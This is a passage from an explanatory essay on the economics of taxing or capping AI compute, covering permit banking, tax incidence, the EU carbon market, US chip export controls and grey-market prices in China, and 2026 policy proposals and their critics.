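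The government can also revise its policy as it learns. Pizer and Prest show that permits then have an advantage over a tax if firms may save them or borrow against next year's. Suppose each unit causes a constant harm of 30, and the government issues 50 permits before discovering that demand has risen and the ideal number is now 90. The next year it issues 130, which is 90 for that year plus 40 to make up the earlier shortfall. If firms foresee this and can borrow, they use the ideal 90 units in both years. With a tax, news about next year's rate does not change what a firm pays today, so if the harm turns out to be greater than expected, the tax is too low until the government changes it.

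From 2004 the American government discussed stricter rules on sulphur dioxide that would not take effect until 2010. Because firms could save their permits, the price of current permits moved with expectations about those rules. It fell from 2006 as the Environmental Protection Agency reconsidered the rules and a court threw them out, and it reached zero well before any new policy began. A tax would have stayed at its old rate throughout. Pizer and Prest conclude that permits do better if policy revisions respond to evidence, and that a tax can do better if the revisions mostly respond to politics.

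Saved permits carry a danger for AI that they did not for sulphur, because they would let a developer sharply increase its compute use in a single year without breaking the cap. A developer that saved 50 permits a year for three years could use 200 units in the fourth.

### When nobody can supply more chips

Buyers can take the extra 40 units under the tax only if that much more compute is available. Suppose the world has only 70 units of compute this year, and demand has risen to P = 140 − C. Without a tax the price is 70, of which 50 is rent to the chips' owners. With a tax of 30, buyers still pay 70, because at any lower price they would want more compute than exists. The owners keep 40 per unit instead of 70. The treasury collects 2,100, use remains at 70 units, and there is no deadweight loss.

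Tax incidence refers to who ultimately bears a tax. Here the owners bear all of it, and the tax slows AI down only if it exceeds 50. A cap of 50 would still restrict use, but it would also leave 20 units of working chips idle, creating a hardware overhang.

Even in the smaller market, the tax would reduce use by less than the first example implied. The supply cost of 20 includes the cost of building the chip. Once a chip is installed, its owner will run it as long as the price after tax exceeds the cost of power and staff. If those costs are 5, a tax of 30 cuts use only from 70 units to 65.

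This protection wears off as chips age and owners decide whether to replace them. An owner who keeps 40 a unit has less reason to order new chips than one who keeps 70, so the tax eventually slows the growth of supply, though the delay could be long. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Newman cites an analyst who expects AI to take most of the world's capacity for making DRAM, the common kind of memory chip, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. While shortages like this last, a compute tax falls mostly on chip owners' windfalls and hardly slows AI.

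### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

If the cost of supplying a unit of compute falls from 20 to 10 in the original market, P = 100 − C, a fixed tax of 30 per unit goes from 1.5 times the supply cost to three times. The price falls from 50 to 40, and use rises from 50 units to 60. A tax set at 150% of the supply cost would instead fall from 30 to 15, and use would rise to 75 units.

A fixed tax per FLOP therefore rises relative to the price of chips, which works against the erosion that felipecalerof describes, but falls relative to the work the chips do. If algorithms get three times as much work from each operation every year, a tax of 30 per unit of compute comes to 30 per unit of work this year, 10 next year and about 3.3 the year after. Whether a developer finds the tax harsher or milder depends on which change is faster and on how much its customers value the extra work.

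Better algorithms can also reduce demand for compute if demand for the work it does is inelastic enough. Suppose an algorithm doubles efficiency in the original market and buyers value compute only for the work it does. The demand curve becomes P = 2(100 − 2C).

| | Before the new algorithm | After the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 80 units | 45 units |
| Tax of 30 | 50 units | 37.5 units |
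| Cap of 50 | 50 units | 45 units, because the cap no longer binds |

The argument is now reversed. The tax still prevents some purchases, with a deadweight loss of about 113, while the cap prevents none. But the taxed buyers get 75 units of work from their compute, up from 50, so AI has not slowed down.

A cap on physical compute, like a tax, lets AI advance. If algorithms triple efficiency each year, a cap of 50 units allows 50 units of effective compute in the first year, 150 in the second and 450 in the third. If rising demand also increases physical compute use under a tax from 50 to 90 units over the first year, effective compute grows 5.4-fold under the tax and threefold under the cap. Measured in doublings, growth under the cap is about two thirds of growth under the tax. The usual contrast between a tax that lets AI grow and a cap that freezes it applies only to a cap on effective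 compute.

### Prices in the European carbon market

Governments have little experience of capping compute, but the European Union has capped carbon dioxide emissions for many years with tradable allowances, each covering one tonne. Cuff's *EU carbon price hits 11-year high as Europe eyes bolder climate policies* reports that the price of an allowance stayed below €10 for a decade, then rose past €28 as reforms began to remove surplus allowances. The price later passed €90, which Power Technology put at 250% of its level at the start of 2021. According to *EU Carbon Prices Hit 2025 Highs* (2025), it reached its record, above €100, in 2023.

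In the early years, companies had so many allowances that the cap barely restrained their emissions, whereas a tax would still have given them a reason to cut. The later rise in permit prices shows how far prices can move, but it is poor evidence about the effect of growing demand, since the EU was withdrawing allowances at the same time.

Carbon price movements in 2026 had even less to do with how many permits factories needed. S&P Global's *EU carbon prices edge closer to Eur89/mt amid bullish sentiment* (2026) reported a price of €88.94 on 9 January. By 13 February the price had fallen 19% to €71.77, and S&P Global's *EU carbon prices hit fresh lows as political rift over ETS intensifies* (2026) connects the fall with politicians' calls to reform the market. RiEnergia (2026) also attributes a summer recovery to policy news. Traders were responding to the rules they expected in the future,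 as Pizer and Prest would expect when companies can save permits.

The European cap also adjusts partly by rule. A market stability reserve takes allowances out of the auctions when too many are in circulation and can release them when they are scarce. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) reports that over 3 billion have been removed since 2023. For a second market, covering buildings and road transport from 2028, ministers have agreed to something like a price ceiling. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that the EU will be able to release 40 million extra allowances if the price exceeds €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. Because the release is limited, the price can still go higher.

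Politicians have also changed the rules directly. In July 2026 the European Commission planned to let companies keep free permits for longer, which CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) links to lobbying by manufacturers. In November the European Parliament voted to raise the reserve's capacity from 400 million to 700 million allowances, so that the EU will cancel fewer of them. Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*, a Czech news report, describes the vote as part of an effort to limit the effect of carbon costs on electricity prices.

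So a real cap may have a release valve too, because politicians may loosen it under pressure from the firms that pay the rent. With a compute cap, a government might do so before the loss reached the 2,450 of the example. That is reassuring if the harm mounts gradually, but if the cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe, this pressure is the main reason to doubt that it would hold.

### American chip controls on China

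American export controls are a closer parallel, since they limit the AI chips that one country's firms can buy. The United States does not allow companies to ship Nvidia's B300 chips to mainland China. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) collects prices from several news organisations for a server with eight of these chips.

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China |
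|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan |
| Early December 2026 | about 22 million yuan ($3 million) |

The same article gives American prices of $770,000 to $1.2 million, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* gives $500,000 to $600,000. Chinese buyers were therefore paying between two and a half and six times as much. These figures are rough, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that some online sellers may be middlemen or fraudsters with no server to sell.

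A binding limit on quantity should produce a gap of this size. Much of the fivefold rise, however, came from a tighter limit, so not all of it is the growing scarcity rent of the example. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the price of a B300 system at $2.8 million in early November, when Nvidia was restricting rentals to Chinese customers abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November then required data centres to get approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips.

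A trader in Shenzhen gives the same explanation in The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post investigation. He says that prices rise when the American government or Nvidia restricts supply, but that beyond some point demand becomes very low, which is bad for business. He is describing a movement along the demand curve. H100 rents rose much less outside China, which gives some idea of how much prices might have risen without the tightening.

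China also restricts its own buyers. It halted deliveries of 600,000 of the less advanced H200 chips in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми* in 24 Chasa. The price of a B300 in Shenzhen therefore reflects two governments' limits, as well as the cost and risk of smuggling.

Some of the money that a tax would have sent to a treasury goes to smugglers instead. One trader said that people in the business had earned about $15 million a month, though nobody has verified this. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found middlemen across Asia who connect buyers with suppliers. It also reports the arrest in California of two people whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Thieves also target AI hardware, which 24 Chasa says accounts for much of a 29% rise in the value of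 stolen cargo in California.

The example helps explain why evasion can get worse under a fixed cap. A firm that evades the tax saves 30 a unit however high demand goes, but the gain from evading the cap is the scarcity rent, which rises with demand from 30 to 70 a unit. A government that keeps a cap fixed while demand grows should therefore expect to spend more on enforcement each year.

The November rule also moved chips to other buyers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports a surge of B300s for sale after the rule. According to Freedom Bunker, the hourly rent of a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 about a month later. A limit on one country's buyers can leave the world's total use of compute almost unchanged. A national tax could have a similar effect if firms moved their computing abroad.

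After demand rises, a cap gives firms more reason than a tax to look for ways to save compute, because saving one unit is worth 90 to a firm under the cap and 50 to a firm under the tax. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the controls gave Chinese developers this incentive, and they cite DeepSeek's models as the result. Newman thinks this is exaggerated, because American companies have also pursued efficiency aggressively and have cut the cost of a given level of capability about tenfold a year.

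Newman estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind, which fits the earlier point about physical caps. Chinese developers have kept improving their models under a limit on chips, though he thinks they rely heavily on American models to do it. The shortage seems to have hurt them more in deployment. Newman writes that China has too few data centres to support AI use as heavy as that now emerging in the United States, even for models that Chinese companies have already trained.

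## Proposals to tax or cap compute, and the objections to them

Export controls limit what another country's firms can buy. Most of the proposals debated in 2026 would instead tax or cap domestic compute. They apply to different quantities, such as operations, tokens, electricity or revenue, and the choice of quantity largely determines how rising demand affects a proposal.

### A rising tax with a cap above it

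felipecalerof would limit the number of operations each company may spend on R&D in a year, including failed runs. Below that limit, a tax would begin at some threshold, so that small companies pay nothing, and its rate would climb as use approached the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. It would also work sooner, since felipecalerof expects limits on research to slow progress only in the medium to long term.

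Suppose a company's demand for research compute is P = 100 − C, compute costs 20 a unit, and the cap is 70 units. The company pays no tax on its first 20 units, and the tax on each unit after that is 1 higher than on the unit before. It buys 50 units and pays a tax of 30 on the last. If every unit becomes worth 40 more, it buys 70. With only a flat tax of 30, it would have bought 90. If the value of each unit rises by another 40, the company would want 90 units under the rising tax, but the cap limits it to 70. The scheme then works like an ordinary cap, and the last unit is worth 40 more than its cost plus tax.

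A company could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. In the example, an extra unit of allowance would be worth about 40 to the company. This reward for safety work would grow with demand.

To slow job losses, felipecalerof proposes a tax on AI deployment that rises with a model's capability. The proposal assumes that stronger models replace workers while weaker ones mostly help them. A flat rate would be better if job losses turned out to follow the total amount of AI use, and the tax would be unnecessary if AI were not replacing workers. Growing demand would raise use at any given tax rate, but customers who switched to stronger models would also pay a higher rate. The tax would be difficult to apply because capability is hard to measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games depending on its harness,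 and a tax office would have to decide which score to use.

### Taxes on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for research into a tax on the tokens that models process for customers. AI companies with revenue above some threshold would pay a percentage of what they bill final consumers for tokens. Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, so a country without its own AI industry would still get money from its citizens' use.

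Providers could cheat by under-reporting tokens, since outsiders see only the finished text. They could hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning, or claim to have run a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud companies check the figures in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the provider's reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the provider pays according to the average token use for that type of model. Norway has used a similar method against tax evasion.
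3. If that fails too, the provider has to show auditors how the model generated its output.

The first two methods are unsolved research problems, so a tax introduced now would depend on the third, which companies would resist because it exposes trade secrets.

Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier tax base than operations. If a provider halves the operations needed for 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations brings in half as much, while the tokens still replace the same amount of human work. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so if competition makes the provider pass on the saving, the price and the tax both halve. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but tokens are also a poor measure of work. In Vats and Golev's test, one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

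As demand rises, a token tax lets use grow and collects more money. But it would have little effect on the demand that drove the 2026 shortage, because much of that demand came from businesses, whose purchases would be exempt.

### Permits for electricity

Bornstein and Bedi would limit the electricity that AI companies use for inference, with permits that companies could trade or save for later years. They leave out training, which felipecalerof most wants to restrict, because they think a cap on all compute would harm research.

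In their model, a company chooses how many operations, x, to perform. More operations reduce the model's errors, which cost the company x^(−k), and each operation costs a. The best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If each operation also uses up a permit worth b, the best choice falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The second formula takes the permit price as given and leaves out the number of permits the government issues, so it describes a tax of b per operation rather than a cap. If accuracy became four times as valuable, use under this tax would double to 14.1. A real cap would keep use at 7.1, but the permit price would rise sevenfold.

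The way companies get their permits weakens the result further. Under benchmarking, each company would receive free permits in proportion to the operations it performs. A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would later receive enough free permits to replace those it used for an extra operation. It would gain by using less electricity per operation, but would have little reason to perform fewer operations.

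### Data centres in American politics

American lawmakers have mostly targeted data centres. In the November 2026 midterms, at least 50 local ballot measures in 13 states concerned them, and voters nearly always chose tighter limits, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027.

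| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Senator Wyden's draft bill | Tax gross receipts from data-centre services, at a rate not yet set, and end several tax breaks |
| Senator Gallego's policy paper | Tax data centres' gross revenue at 10% |
| Senator Moreno's bill | Tax data centres by the value of the incentives they get from states and local governments |
| Senator Warner's bill | Stop data centres without a strong environmental certificate from deducting equipment costs at once |
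| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need |

Only the last of these has passed either house. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The bill applies to data centres above 20 megawatts and still needs the House's approval, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cites an estimate from one sponsor's office that data centres would pay about $55 billion towards transmission over a decade, some $35 billion more than under present policy. The charge is for the grid, so it would not rise just because a chip-hour became more valuable.

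Wyden's draft comes closest to a compute tax, and he will chair the Senate committee responsible for taxes. A tax set as a percentage of receipts rises with rental prices. At Gallego's 10%, the tax on renting an H100 for an hour would have risen from 17 cents in October 2025 to about 24 cents in March 2026. But a company that does research in its own data centre has no receipts from that computing to tax. Unless the law assigned a price to such use, the tax would miss much of the compute that felipecalerof worries about.

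The tax breaks matter less to AI companies than the political debate suggests. A company that buys $100 million of chips and pays a 21% tax on profits saves $21 million if it can deduct the whole cost at once. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the saving is worth about $18 million at an 8% interest rate, so losing the break raises the cost of the chips by roughly 3%. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) gives an estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

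A halt to building data centres would go further than any of these taxes. felipecalerof objects that it would restrict both weak and strong AI, including scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. As demand grew, the owners of existing data centres could charge more. They could also replace old chips with better ones as far as their power supply allowed, so a halt would slow the growth of compute but not stop it.

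### Why economists object to taxing an input

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume, not the inputs businesses use to produce it. briancalbrecht considers this the most important argument against a compute tax, because compute is becoming an input to almost everything, including drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

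Suppose a drug company can screen a set of molecules with $100 of compute or $120 of laboratory work. A 30% tax on compute raises the cost of the first method to $130, so the company uses the laboratory instead. The same screening now costs $20 more than it did without the tax, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without changing how the company made it.

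If a company has no good substitute for the taxed compute, it pays the tax and passes on at least part of it, as do the firms that buy from it. briancalbrecht compares this to tariffs, saying a 10% tariff on car parts can become an effective 30% on the finished car. A tax that applies only once cannot have that effect if every seller keeps the same percentage mark-up, because a 10% tax on an input then raises the final price by at most 10%. But a tax on every sale can compound. If a chip owner rents to a cloud company, which rents to an AI developer, which sells to a software firm, a 10% tax on the full price of each transaction adds 33% in total. A tax on gross receipts could compound in this way unless it exempts compute that the buyer resells.

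The second part of the objection is that compute is capital. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that taxing the normal return on capital, the minimum return investors need to invest at all, discourages them from building more of it. briancalbrecht adds that if investors can easily invest elsewhere, workers bear the tax through lower wages. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) liken a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

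They would instead tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt businesses, so that the tax could not cascade. briancalbrecht objects less to this, but says it is just a sales tax and should not be called a compute tax.

Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for rents, the part of a return above what was needed to attract the investment, because taxing rents does not discourage investment. Owners of scarce chips seem to have earned large rents in 2026. But the prospect of high rents persuades companies to build more data centres, so taxing away all the rents would prolong the shortage.

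They also think compute taxes could be useful in a more distant economy where autonomous AI systems own much of the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then miss most of the economy. In their simplest model of this, the best yearly tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

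### A temporary tax in an emergency

Peter McCluskey replied to briancalbrecht on his own blog, Bayesian Investor, where he had suggested a tax on AI chips in an earlier post. He accepts that the tax would be inefficient but says briancalbrecht is asking about normal times. McCluskey has in mind a sudden loss of jobs that cuts tax revenue just as the government needs more money for welfare. His plan already includes a 30% value-added tax, a 2% tax on land values and a 35% tax on corporate profits, but still leaves a trillion-dollar gap. He argues that a few years of an inefficient tax might be better than a debt crisis and the political turmoil that could follow.

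A trillion dollars is about 25 times what Anthropic was spending on compute per year in late 2026, and no tax on today's compute could raise that much. But if AI replaced a large share of workers, employers would spend on compute some of what they now spend on wages, so the tax base would be much larger in the emergency McCluskey describes.

A short, unexpected tax also does less damage than a permanent one, because owners would keep running the chips they already have. Korinek and Lockwood find that a surprise tax on existing capital is more efficient than a lasting tax on its returns, but they consider it impractical because investors would fear a repeat. McCluskey wants lawmakers to have draft legislation ready, but this would warn investors, who might then build fewer data centres before any emergency arrived.

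### Revenue, jobs and catastrophe

Korinek and Lockwood are judging taxes as a way to raise money, and they explicitly leave out social harms and existential risk. A tax meant to slow AI has to reduce use, while a tax meant for revenue needs use to continue. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that the two aims pull against each other for this reason. In the market of the last section, with demand of P = 100 − C rising to P = 140 − C and a supply cost of 20, the figures are:

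| Tax per unit | Before the rise in demand | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 units, revenue 700 | 110 units, revenue 1,100 |
| 40 | 40 units, revenue 1,600 | 80 units, revenue 3,200 |
| 70 | 10 units, revenue 700 | 50 units, revenue 3,500 |

Before demand rises, a tax of 10 raises as much revenue as a tax of 70 but leaves seven times as much compute in use. At a given tax rate, the growth in use that worries a safety regulator also increases tax revenue.

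A tax on compute would raise little money for now. Epoch AI put American spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% of output in early 2025, so a 10% tax on it would have raised at most 0.06% of output. Gordon and Patel add that the base of a tax on training shrinks as training becomes more efficient, though it need not, since developers' spending has risen while their methods improved. Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income in general more effectively, because they expect most of AI's gains to go to capital.

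A moderate tax does little to protect jobs where AI is much cheaper than people. If £10,000 of compute can replace a clerk paid £40,000, the tax would have to be 300% before the clerk was as cheap. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms, it would have to be 3,900%. A smaller tax could still save jobs where the costs are close. Korinek and Lockwood accept that discouraging technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile if it is costly to compensate them in other ways. The token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues would not discourage firms from replacing staff with AI, because it exempts business customers. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American think tank ITIF, doubts that there is a problem to solve, estimating that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation.

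The standard objections matter much less if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, which would be far worse than a few wasted laboratory hours. briancalbrecht distrusts such reasoning because anyone can claim a large external harm or benefit. He thinks compute might even deserve a subsidy, since one firm's progress helps others. But if the danger is real, the measure has to keep dangerous training and research below some limit. A fixed tax doesn't guarantee that when demand is growing, and a tax on consumers' tokens doesn't apply to research.

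### Moving abroad

ITIF warns that a compute tax would send investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. briancalbrecht expects training runs to move to Canada or the Gulf. According to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*, President Trump made a similar argument about limits on building data centres, saying China would take any that Americans didn't want.

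McCluskey concedes that he had neglected the risk of relocation, but replies that data centres take years to move and that distance slows responses to users. Slower responses are a stronger reason to keep chatbots nearby than training runs, which do not serve users in real time. A token tax based on the customer's location would still apply if the servers moved, but it would not cover training runs because they have no customers. Relocation therefore most threatens the taxes meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

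Under felipecalerof's limits on companies, a government could count a company's compute in every country, but the company might then move its headquarters. felipecalerof thinks the United States could act alone if it were far enough ahead of China, and would otherwise need an international agreement. Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away to discourage companies from leaving, which is partly why their cap is so loose.

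Smaller countries that tax AI risk retaliation. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce token taxes together, so that their combined market is too large to punish easily.

### Free models and false labels

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. If a task costs $10 with a company's model and $13 with an open one that works as well, a tax of more than 30% on the company's model makes the open one cheaper. As felipecalerof acknowledges, open models therefore limit how high a deployment tax can go, and that limit falls as they improve. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, as well as hardware that reports how its owner uses it, but both need further research. A tax on chip-hours would be harder to avoid by switching to an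 open model, since open models also need chips, but it would apply to weak and strong models alike.

A tax that starts above a threshold gives companies a reason to split up. In the earlier example, a company that uses 50 units pays 465 in tax. Two companies that use 25 units each pay 30 in total, and three companies that divide the 50 units equally pay nothing. felipecalerof proposes adding together the compute of related companies, which requires regulators to find out who controls each company.

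Companies can also call research something else. briancalbrecht argues that any definition of taxable compute will be either so narrow that companies can get around it or so broad that it taxes everything with a processor, and that lobbyists will fight over each exemption. felipecalerof would count as research any compute that a company controls if the output helps its research, including compute used to generate artificial training data. Companies already track their compute closely, and a regulator could check their figures by subtracting inference from the total.

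A company could evade this check by claiming that its customers send long requests. Epoch AI estimates that a chip-hour produces 40 times as many output tokens when requests are short as when they are very long, so a company that reports a modest number of tokens could still be doing a great deal of research. To detect this, regulators would need records of what the chips were doing, some of which cloud companies already collect. felipecalerof's cap on single training runs is a partial safeguard, because one enormous run is harder to disguise as serving customers than thousands of small experiments.

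### When the highest bidder is the most dangerous

Under a tax, compute still goes to whoever will pay the most for it, which may be a company using AI to speed up its own AI research. A company that expects this research to put it far ahead of its rivals could outbid every hospital and university. Taxing AI research at a higher rate than other uses helps only if the rate keeps up with what the company will pay, which is one reason to add a cap on top of the tax, as felipecalerof does.

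Even without such a company, it isn't obvious that expensive compute makes AI safer, because safety research needs compute too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this problem. Developers compete for a prize, and each divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. A developer's performance is

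p = B X_p^β,

where X_p is the compute it spends on performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ),

where X_s is the compute it spends on safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β how strongly more of it helps. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves.

For identical developers, dearer compute raises the chance of a safe outcome only if

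θ > α/β.

If a developer halves both kinds of spending, its odds of safety are multiplied by 0.5^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 2, odds of 3 to 1 improve to about 4.2 to 1, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 2.5 to 1. Jensen and colleagues checked the condition numerically for many values but did not prove it. They also note that there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so nobody knows which side of the threshold real developers are on.

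The model also covers the case felipecalerof expects, in which willingness to pay rises. If the prize and the cost of a disaster both double while the price of compute stays the same, developers behave as though the price had halved. Under a fixed tax, they buy more compute, and AI becomes less safe if θ is above the threshold. Under a cap that holds each developer's total compute at the same level, they divide it as they did before.

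A tax or cap that restrains only the leading developers could also reduce safety. Jensen explains in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that safety tends to be lower when competitors are evenly matched, because each is tempted to neglect it to win. A progressive tax charges the largest developers most, which helps the others catch up. In Jensen's model, giving one developer compute so cheap that nobody can compete with it makes a disaster very unlikely, but a small discount can make a disaster more likely.

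Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that it would probably be much better to tie a discount or tax to what developers do, such as charging less to those that pass a safety audit. felipecalerof's proposal works in the same way, giving developers a larger research allowance if their safety case is approved. It would reward real precautions only if regulators could tell a good safety case from a merely persuasive one, and companies would gain more from a persuasive case as compute became more valuable.
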